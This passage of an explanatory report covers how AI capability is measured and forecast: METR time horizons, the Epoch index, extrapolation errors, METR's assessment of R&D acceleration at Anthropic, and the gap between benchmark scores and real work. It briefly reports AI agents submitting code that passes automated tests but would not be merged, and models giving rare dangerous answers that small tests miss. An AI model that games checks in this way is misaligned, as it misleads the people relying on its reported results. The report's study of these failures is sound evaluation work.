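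Lewis considers the choice of curve a minor problem, because reasonable alternatives would leave the broad trend much the same. A more serious problem is that designers build benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If AI progress were slowing while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, scores could keep rising at a steady pace. Item response theory can detect this, but only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. Lewis doubts that this holds for tests of chess, coding and general knowledge alike. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

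The index has also produced distances between models that don't match most people's impressions. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, although many people found the later jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many notable models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the jump seem smaller, or that sparse data had made the estimates for older models unreliable. Lewis attributes the mismatch to the index's statistical assumptions, which give no reason to expect its distances to match anyone's sense of progress.

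Loss has an exact unit, since a fall of one in base 2 saves one bit per token. But Lewis compares it to reaction time, which psychologists can measure in milliseconds but which is only weakly related to intelligence, so someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as clever. OpenAI's essay predicts that smaller reductions in loss near the floor will bring larger leaps in intelligence. Loss can even put models in the wrong order when their later training differs, as it did for GPT-4.5 and o3.

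### Hours of human time

An hour can be an exact unit of time without being an equal step of ability. Still, hours look like a true unit, since zero hours means no time at all, six hours is twice three, and employers pay for work by the hour. Vaintrob is more relaxed about time horizons than about most benchmarks for this reason.

Lewis shows what would follow if equal steps in time horizon meant equal gains in capability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. The 426-minute gap is larger than Opus 4.5's entire time horizon, so a single update would have added more capability than the whole history of computing before it. The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but the same odd result follows for any quantity that doubles every six months, because the latest seven months always add more than all the time before them.

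Counting doublings instead of hours avoids this result and changes which advances look large. Lee lists horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The last step is by far the largest in hours but the smallest in doublings, at 2.0, compared with 3.0, 3.3 and 2.2 for the earlier ones.

Lewis offers a reason to prefer doublings. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them:

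time = exp(k(difficulty − person's ability))

where k is a positive constant. An adult can answer a times-table question almost at once but might need weeks with textbooks for a question from a mathematics PhD exam. If the formula is right, the logarithm of human time rises in a straight line with difficulty. An AI system that gains the same amount of ability every year would then have a time horizon that doubles at a regular pace. The exponential would come from the way people slow down on harder tasks, while AI ability itself rose steadily. Psychologists use similar formulas for how long people take to answer test questions.

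Lewis accepts that one could instead treat time as the real measure of ability. On that view, a child who grows up to be a mathematician becomes many orders of magnitude better at maths, and an AI system could be a thousand times better than the average expert and still be far below the best.

### A tenfold gain that is easier than another

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They used a spline, a smooth curve joined from several pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as human time rises. Their fuller statistical model is a form of item response theory in which all the systems share one steepness. A task's difficulty is the height of the spline at its human time, plus a random amount for its family and another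 for the task itself. They also allowed for repeated runs giving similar results. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of runs by one system on one task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

Over most of the range, difficulty for AI rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans need, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours therefore requires a much larger gain in ability than extending it from 3 to 30 minutes, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

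To test whether the spline was fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from a fit to the other four. Their estimates beat a straight-line version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the advantage was too small to rule out chance.

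The correction matters less for METR's chart as a whole. Nguyen and Fithian found that the abilities from their model, once rescaled, matched the logarithm of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons recalculated with the spline. They attribute this to the flat stretch being short and to each system's ability depending on its results on every task. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of AI ability, measured in log-odds of success on these tasks, than of hours. The spacing of the points is about right, but the labels in minutes are misleading in the flat stretch.

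The relationship may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest task in the data. Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could flatten again or become steep for longer tasks, which a check on the straight-line fit would miss. The relationship also varies with the kind of work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on everyday computer use, reports that 76.3% of the tasks that take skilled people longest were hard for the agents, but so were 44.4% of the tasks that people find easy.

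### How a scale can earn its unit

Temperature measurement once had the same problem, because mercury and alcohol expand differently as they warm, so thermometers made with them gave different scales. Scientists solved it by refining theory and measurement together. Lewis hopes that AI measurement could follow the same path but doubts that it will soon, partly because the curves of existing measures have such different shapes.

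A scale gains credibility if it makes some other relationship simple. Loss meets this criterion best, because it follows a power law in computing power over many orders of magnitude. But that law connects loss to what developers put into a model, and the resulting abilities have been less predictable. The ECI and the time horizon partly meet the criterion. The ECI rises in a straight line within each period, although Ho and colleagues used no dates in fitting it. METR's time horizons grow exponentially, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates are not used in fitting them either. These trends are weaker evidence than the power law for loss, because their pace also depends on how much companies spend and when designers publish harder tests.

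Agreement between scales helps too, provided they don't share the same distortions. ECI points and the logarithm of the time horizon agree closely, and both show progress speeding up in 2024. Lewis suspects that the way both measures are built produced this acceleration. The ECI's benchmarks from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, and most of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. METR's suite changes in a similar way. Roughly the shortest quarter of its tasks are single programming steps, and most of the rest are longer problems that need every step to be right, so a small gain in accuracy per step produces a much larger gain on the whole problem. METR's trend bends upwards at about the point where models have mastered the single steps.

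Lewis also points to WeirdML, a benchmark with low steepness, on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. But Lewis calls the case far from conclusive, because the statistical fit may have adjusted correctly for the steeper tests, in which case the acceleration is real. Refitting the index on only the older or only the newer benchmarks might not settle the question, since less data could hide a real acceleration. The same doubt applies to the twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which METR estimated partly from index points. That speed-up would disappear if a recent point represented half as much ability as an older one.

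Thermometers also had fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water. Human performance can provide similar reference points on the rubric scales, which rate what each question demands. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* places people on those scales and finds that language models overtook good 13- to 14-year-old students in 2023–2024, wherever a comparison was possible. This shows when models passed a particular group of people, but not whether going from level 3 to level 4 is as large a gain as going from 4 to 5.

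None of the four scales is closely tied to something people value. Time horizons come closest, because hours are also a unit of labour. Yet while horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025–2026, the effect METR measured on programmers' speed went, according to Lewis's summary, from a 20% slowdown to a speed-up of at most about 20%. The ECI is less closely tied. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's staff said that the index had no human baseline and that they were working on linking it to measures that are easier to interpret.

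Lewis concludes that money is the least bad measure. What customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, but not how much more capable the model is. METR's expenditure horizon is already in dollars, though so far it covers one project. Broader economic figures are harder to interpret, because subsidies and competition also affect them. AI companies' revenue is growing roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment remains hard to detect.

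## Projecting a trend forward in time

Forecasters extend the trend on a capability scale to estimate when AI systems will reach a level none has reached. They choose a measure, decide which models to include, fit a curve to the scores by date, and find the date when the extended curve crosses the target level. The method works even if equal steps on the scale don't represent equal gains in capability, because plotting the same time-horizon curve in hours or in doublings gives the same date. But the curve has to keep its shape beyond the data, and a small change in the fitted rate can move the date by years.

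### From 16 hours to a work-year

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when an AI system will have a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of roughly 16 hours in April 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed pace, the time needed is

time = doubling time × log₂(target/starting horizon)

The target is 125 times the starting horizon, or almost exactly seven doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, METR's first published estimate, it will reach the target in 49 months, in May 2030. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the estimate reported in November 2026, it will reach the target in 25 months, in May 2028.

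| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months at a 7-month doubling time | Months at a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 6 | 42 | 21 |
| 16 hours | 7 | 49 | 25 |
| 8 hours | 8 | 56 | 29 |

If the true starting horizon is 8 hours instead of 16, the forecast date is one doubling time later, whatever the target. An error in the doubling time applies to each of the seven doublings, so a one-month error moves the date by seven months. A lower starting point alone would delay the faster forecast to May 2030 only if the true horizon in April 2026 were ten minutes.

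The choice of target can matter as much as the rate. Models would reach a horizon of one work-month (167 hours) in only 12 months at the faster pace. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add about a year if the 50% horizon stayed ten times as long as the 80% horizon, as METR found for Claude Opus 4.6. That ratio may not be stable. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 essay about the doubling time, noticed that after OpenAI's o3 the 80% horizon seemed to return to its older, slower trend while the 50% horizon kept its faster one.

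Forecasters also disagree about which horizon would have the consequences they care about. The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know which time horizon corresponds to this milestone, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles, since an uplift of one means no speedup. An uplift of 1.5 would rise to 2 after one doubling and to 3 after another.

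Two people can expect similar benchmark scores and still give very different dates for human-level AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that transformative AI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much closer each thinks benchmark progress brings human-level AI.

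### A few recent points

Fitting only recent models keeps an older, slower trend from lowering the forecast, but it gives each measurement more influence. If six models are released three months apart, the true doubling time is four months, and the last model's measured horizon is twice its true value, the fitted doubling time is 3.4 months. With fourteen models at the same spacing, the same error gives a doubling time of 3.9 months.

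METR faced this choice in its first paper, whose seven-month doubling time is based on models going back to 2019. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR also mentioned that the doubling time might have shortened in 2024 to three to five months, but only six models supported that estimate. The faster estimate turned out to predict later progress better.

### Exponential or faster

METR fitted an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time, to data on models released from 2019 to March 2025. The exponential fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. METR decided against a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimated ceilings.

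Epoch AI's test for acceleration is closer to what forecasters do. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to models released before a cutoff, measured how well each curve predicted the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated this. On the three measures that showed acceleration, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI concluded it could not determine a precise growth rate.

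Curves that agree for six months can diverge widely over two years. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 19 months, compared with 25 at a constant rate. If each takes 10% longer, they take 34 months. The curve with shortening doubling times rests on a strong assumption, since it implies that the horizon becomes infinite within 36 months.

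A one-off jump can also look like a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Suppose the time horizon normally doubles every six months, and a new training method adds two extra doublings in one year. The horizon then doubles four times that year, or once every three months on average. A forecaster who extends that rate will expect seven more doublings in 21 months, but they will take 42 months if the jump does not happen again.

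### Which models count

Most capability charts include only models that set a record when they came out. This can exaggerate progress, because among equally good models the one with the luckiest measurement sets the record. If each measurement has a typical error of half a doubling, the best of two equal models will look about 0.3 doublings too capable on average, and the best of five about 0.6. A constant bias would raise the trend line without changing its slope. But the bias has probably grown, making the line a little too steep, because companies now release models more often and METR's measurements became noisier as its suite ran out of hard tasks.

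Epoch AI checked for part of this problem by repeating its analysis on all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. It also filled in daily values between records, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. The acceleration appeared in every version. METR warns that its chart is not a complete list of the most capable models, since it lacks the capacity to test them all. In May 2026, METR had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

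A record line can also get steeper when a faster-growing company takes the lead. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes this effect in company revenue. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, combined growth went from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026, an increase that didn't require either company to speed up. A forecaster who extended the rise in the combined rate would overestimate growth once Anthropic made up most of the total.

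Companies use their newest systems internally for some time before releasing them, so a chart of public models lags behind the frontier. A constant lag does not affect the slope of the trend. But if a forecaster dates older models by their release and the newest ones by the end of training, the newest points shift earlier relative to the rest, and progress appears to accelerate.

### Spending and the range of the test

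Projecting a trend by calendar date assumes that the causes of past progress will keep growing at the same rate. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast pace since 2024 came largely from companies expanding reinforcement learning, which had started from a small share of their computing power. If a company spends 1% of its computing power on reinforcement learning, it can increase that tenfold by diverting a small share from other uses, and tenfold again by diverting everything else. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. The essay's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 and a full return to seven-month doublings in 2027.

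Total computing power can't grow at the present rate for long either. The same essay estimates that continuing to scale after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. In the worked example, the trend needs about two more years of rising investment to reach its target in 2028, and about four to reach it in 2030.

Finally, a projection can go far beyond what the test has measured. A 2,000-hour horizon is six doublings beyond the 30-hour limit of METR's January 2026 suite, so only one of the seven doublings in the example falls within the range of the tasks. Nobody has observed whether success declines with task length in the same way for projects that take people months.

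### How earlier projections fared

A projection made in 2025 using METR's seven-month doubling time would have badly underestimated the growth in time horizons over the following year and a half. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about one hour in February 2025, and compares two projections with the published measurements.

| Model | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured 50% horizon |
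|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.3 hours, later revised to 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 hours | 11 hours | about 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 6.6 hours | 27 hours | about 40 hours |

The measurements come from different versions of METR's suite, and the later ones are very uncertain, but the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval is still above the slower projection. The predicted slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the reported doubling time was still 3.6 months. It is too early to check the second half of that forecast, a return to the old pace in 2027.

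People who followed the field closely also guessed too low. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecaster who revised his expectations after Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 exceeded them. He notes that one surprise would mean little, since some models are bound to improve by large jumps, but Opus 4.6 then exceeded his expectations again.

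Forecasts of ordinary benchmark scores made the opposite error. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that in the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. Respondents to a separate survey expected 88% by the end of 2025, but the result was 81%. Flawed tasks may have held the scores down, but the same benchmark reached 95% in June 2026, so the forecasters were mostly wrong about the timing.

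Progress on time horizons was much closer to the scenario. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the central forecast behind *AI 2027*, but more slowly than the curve in the original chart, which the group had drawn incorrectly. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, concluded that everything the scenario had scheduled for August had essentially happened by the end of September. That is too generous, because no model had reached the predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by then.

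The group's later grades depended even more on what it measured. A discussion on the website Second Thoughts cites an overall grade of 65% of the predicted progress, based mostly on benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of the predicted amount. Revenue at the leading companies was 80% of the forecast, and one of the people behind the scenario replied that revenue had since passed the forecast.

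Forecasts based on computing power have worked well for pretraining loss but poorly for most individual benchmarks. In 2026, the scores of Anthropic's models rose much faster than before, although growth in training compute did not accelerate. A projection from training compute alone would have missed the change.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, METR interviewed about 15 staff and saw scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR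 accepts no payment for such work, although companies give it free use of their models.

METR estimated the 1.9-fold speed-up (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) by comparing the slope of AECI scores before and after October 2025. Its broader estimate, about twice the earlier rate with a range of 1.3 to 3, is an overall judgement from all the evidence it saw and covers only well-specified tasks.

Newer models raised the estimate. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its report on Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 in its report on Haiku 5.5. METR reached 1.9 by including unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that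 Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. The internal models make that argument hard to defend, but the case for a lasting change depends heavily on three systems that outsiders can't test.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. The evidence for this share is weaker than for the speed-up itself. In informal polls, staff estimated the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but Infobae reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

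METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

Readers can't check most of this reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they relied on redacted evidence. It acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

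The report's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, lists ways the estimate could be wrong. The true speed-up could be larger if growth is still accelerating or if the index has understated practical effects. The main reasons it could be smaller are that the index focuses on easily checked tasks and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Because the speed-up is a ratio of the later rate to the earlier one, it would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5 if a normal earlier rate would have been 25% higher.

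The public time-horizon data don't show a similar doubling of pace. The doubling time for recent models was about three to four months in January 2026 and was still in that range in November. This doesn't refute the assessment, because the data cover public models from several companies and METR changed its suite in between. But a forecaster can't simply halve the doubling time. Halving a four-month doubling time would cut the work-year forecast from 28 months to 14, and using the ends of METR's range would give anything from 9 to 22 months.

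### The forecasts of November 2026

The assessment led several forecasters to predict earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI assistance alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their forecasting model.

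Their main forecast is when AI will reach what they call the superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In the update, they all now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They estimated the date of the superhuman researcher in several ways.

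| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
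| Run the group's full model and keep only the histories that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

These forecasts draw repeatedly on METR's assessment and on what AI companies' staff say about their own productivity, so an error in either source would affect several of them at once. The last method keeps only the histories that were improbable under the model, and those may not describe the future well if the model failed for a reason that its settings don't include. Lifland and colleagues looked for such a reason but reached no firm conclusion.

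The group's dates have also moved in both directions. Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (April 2025) gave a substantial chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, and a revision the next month lowered it somewhat. When the group graded its 2025 predictions, Lifland expected full automation of coding in the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. These milestones are not identical, but the changes show how strongly new evidence affects a forecast made this way.

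In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that timelines should be shorter but thinks some people overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and argues that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date dramatically. He also asks why anyone's forecast should depend so much on the exact points on the AECI chart, when the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months.

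Others dispute the cause of the speed-up. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that part of Anthropic's acceleration was the company catching up, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Spending can be the cause even if METR is right about training compute, because it also pays for staff, data and experiments. If rising spending is the main cause, the pace depends on how long investors keep increasing it. If AI assistance is the main cause, each better model could speed up work on the next one, which is why the AI Futures Project's full model gives an earlier date than its simple extrapolations.

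Naam's main objection is that AI systems complete much shorter tasks in real work than these charts suggest, by a factor of 33 in OpenAI's internal data at 80% success. If that gap stayed constant, it would delay any projected date by about 18 months at a 3.6-month doubling time. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. If that slower growth continues, the delay will keep getting longer, but four months is a short period for estimating a rate.

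## From test scores to real work

A capability score records how well a system did on the tasks in a test. The score's external validity, or how well it predicts the system's performance at work, depends on how closely the test resembles that work.

Lee points out that most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Real work often depends on other tasks and other people. Sometimes the goal is unclear or changes partway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is any good.

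Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a list by Kwa and colleagues of ways METR's tasks differ from real work. Because a program has to score every task, the tasks leave little room for open-ended solutions or value judgements. None requires coordinating or competing with other agents. Few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. This conclusion is too strong, because a test with unrealistic tasks can still show which systems are better and how fast they are improving. But the differences are a good reason not to read a 12-hour time horizon as 12 hours of somebody's job.

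Benchmarks sometimes underestimate what AI can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a very large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' time horizons would have suggested, though the projects had unusually precise goals.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

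METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with human judgement on the same code. AI agents submitted pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). METR picked one attempt per task at random and ran the reference tests on it. A reviewer then judged whether the project could merge the change (accept it into its code) without substantial extra work.

In a study of 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, METR found that agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but was not usable as it stood because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. With only 18 tasks, a measured success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points, so the study shows that the problem exists but not how large it is.

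A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, followed in March 2026. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and either accepted each one or asked for changes. On average, their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the automatic tests, and they would not have merged about half of the pull requests that passed. They objected to poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures in the main functionality.

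Maintainers also disagree with each other and sometimes reject good work, so METR had them review human-written changes as a baseline. If maintainers accept 80% of the human changes and 40% of the AI's, the AI's adjusted score is 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' score was about half their benchmark score. However, a contributor can normally revise and resubmit code after a maintainer requests changes, so such a request is not a final rejection. METR also found weaker evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than benchmark scores.

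### Tasks that need judgement

Programmers can run tests on code, but much research work has no such check. Kinniment and colleagues included some of this work in METR's November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America, which relayed a report in MIT Technology Review, models in one task designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored them and found none useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

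Training may explain part of this weakness. Reinforcement learning works best on answers that a program can check, and it may take a long time to find out whether a choice of research direction was right. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same report, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and said that understanding the problem would take much more work.

A count of zero useful designs is a pass/fail result, so it doesn't show whether the designs were worthless or nearly good enough. METR's expenditure-horizon experiment, in which models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, produced more detailed results. According to The Decoder, the project's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the AI's ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful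 checking showed that their gains were random noise. Such errors would be harder to catch in research that takes months to evaluate than in this project, where a training run takes less than two minutes.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how often agents succeed at the work the company's own researchers give them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which probably removed some of the work that is hardest to judge. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the last six months needed at least one human intervention.

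In November, OpenAI published an update that counted only successes without human help. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI had updated its method and that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise does not measure capability alone. The figures understate progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn which tasks suit agents.

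Between August and October, success also varied widely by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with those in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories, and the other rows are narrower.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
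| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

The lowest figure is for a kind of programming, even though leading models solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark's problems are single bugs in public projects, whereas OpenAI's serving code is a large private system. Some of the variation may also come from task length, if monitoring tasks are shorter than coding tasks.

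Agents that fail half the time can still be valuable, depending on how long it takes to check their work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time and its failures are useless. If checking takes 20 minutes, the person spends on average 20 minutes plus 54% of three hours, or just under two hours. If checking takes more than about 83 minutes, using the agent wastes time. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. Even so, the median researcher in OpenAI's survey would have given up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months.

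### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data and a similar chart from Google DeepMind to estimate 80% time horizons of 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

For the benchmark side of the comparison, Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons, using the rule of thumb that a horizon doubles with every five ECI points. The resulting 80% horizons are about nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure, and about six hours, 41 times the Google figure. An error of three ECI points would change a horizon by a factor of 1.5, but there is a large gap even without the conversion. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, has an 80% horizon of four hours, 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI's agents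 several months later.

Critics can reply that the two measures use different people's times. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and in Kwa and colleagues' small test such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own experienced staff, the same task would be rated much shorter by OpenAI than by METR. Dividing the gap of 33 by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of about two to seven. Naam accepts that expert timing could account for a factor of up to ten, which would leave gaps of about three and four. But OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human would take", and if the classifier estimated a newcomer's time, this explanation fails.

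The tasks differ too, because METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, while a researcher at work may ask for something impossible. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to such requests. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If the curve is about as steep as OpenAI's October figures suggest (0.66), that alone shortens the 80% horizon by almost a factor of three. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for impossible requests, so his result depends on the share he assumed.

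Even if the whole gap is real, a constant gap would push back the forecast dates without changing the rate of progress. A 100-fold gap would push them back by about two years.

### Whether the gap is constant

Naam's claim that the gap is widening rests on OpenAI's figures alone, because Google published figures for only one period. One can roughly check the claim by fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two success rates for March and again to the two for October, with the two groups of tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. The result depends on whether the curve's steepness is allowed to change between the two months.

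| Fit | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steepness for each month | 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes (2.6 times) | 13 to 16 minutes (1.3 times) |
| Same steepness in both months | 37 minutes to 2 hours 30 minutes (4.1 times) | 7 to 28 minutes (4.1 times) |

Over the same seven months, a benchmark horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown 3.9-fold. With a separate steepness for each month, the gap widened about 1.5-fold at 50% success and threefold at 80%, but with a single steepness for all months, the gap stayed about the same.

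The version with one steepness matches all four of OpenAI's figures to within two percentage points, and METR found that a shared steepness gave the best predictions on its own data. This is slight evidence that the gap is constant. But both versions extend the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, and Naam worked from OpenAI's charts, which cover more task lengths. The available evidence isn't enough to tell whether the gap is growing.

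This choice has less effect on the size of the gap at 50% success. In both versions, OpenAI's October horizon is between two and two and a half hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported benchmark horizon was about 40 hours, which is 16 to 18 times as long, without adjusting for who did the timing.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Developers also test a model on only hundreds or thousands of queries, while a widely used model answers billions a day. If a dangerous answer occurs once in 100,000 queries, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of producing one. A model answering a million queries a day would produce about ten daily. A test of 1,000 queries with no failures is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million queries.

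Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small tests. They replaced the yes-or-no outcome of each query with its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe in a single trial but has an elicitation probability of 0.1%. The method has five steps:

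1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query, either by sampling many answers or, more cheaply, by calculating the probability the model gives to a particular harmful answer.
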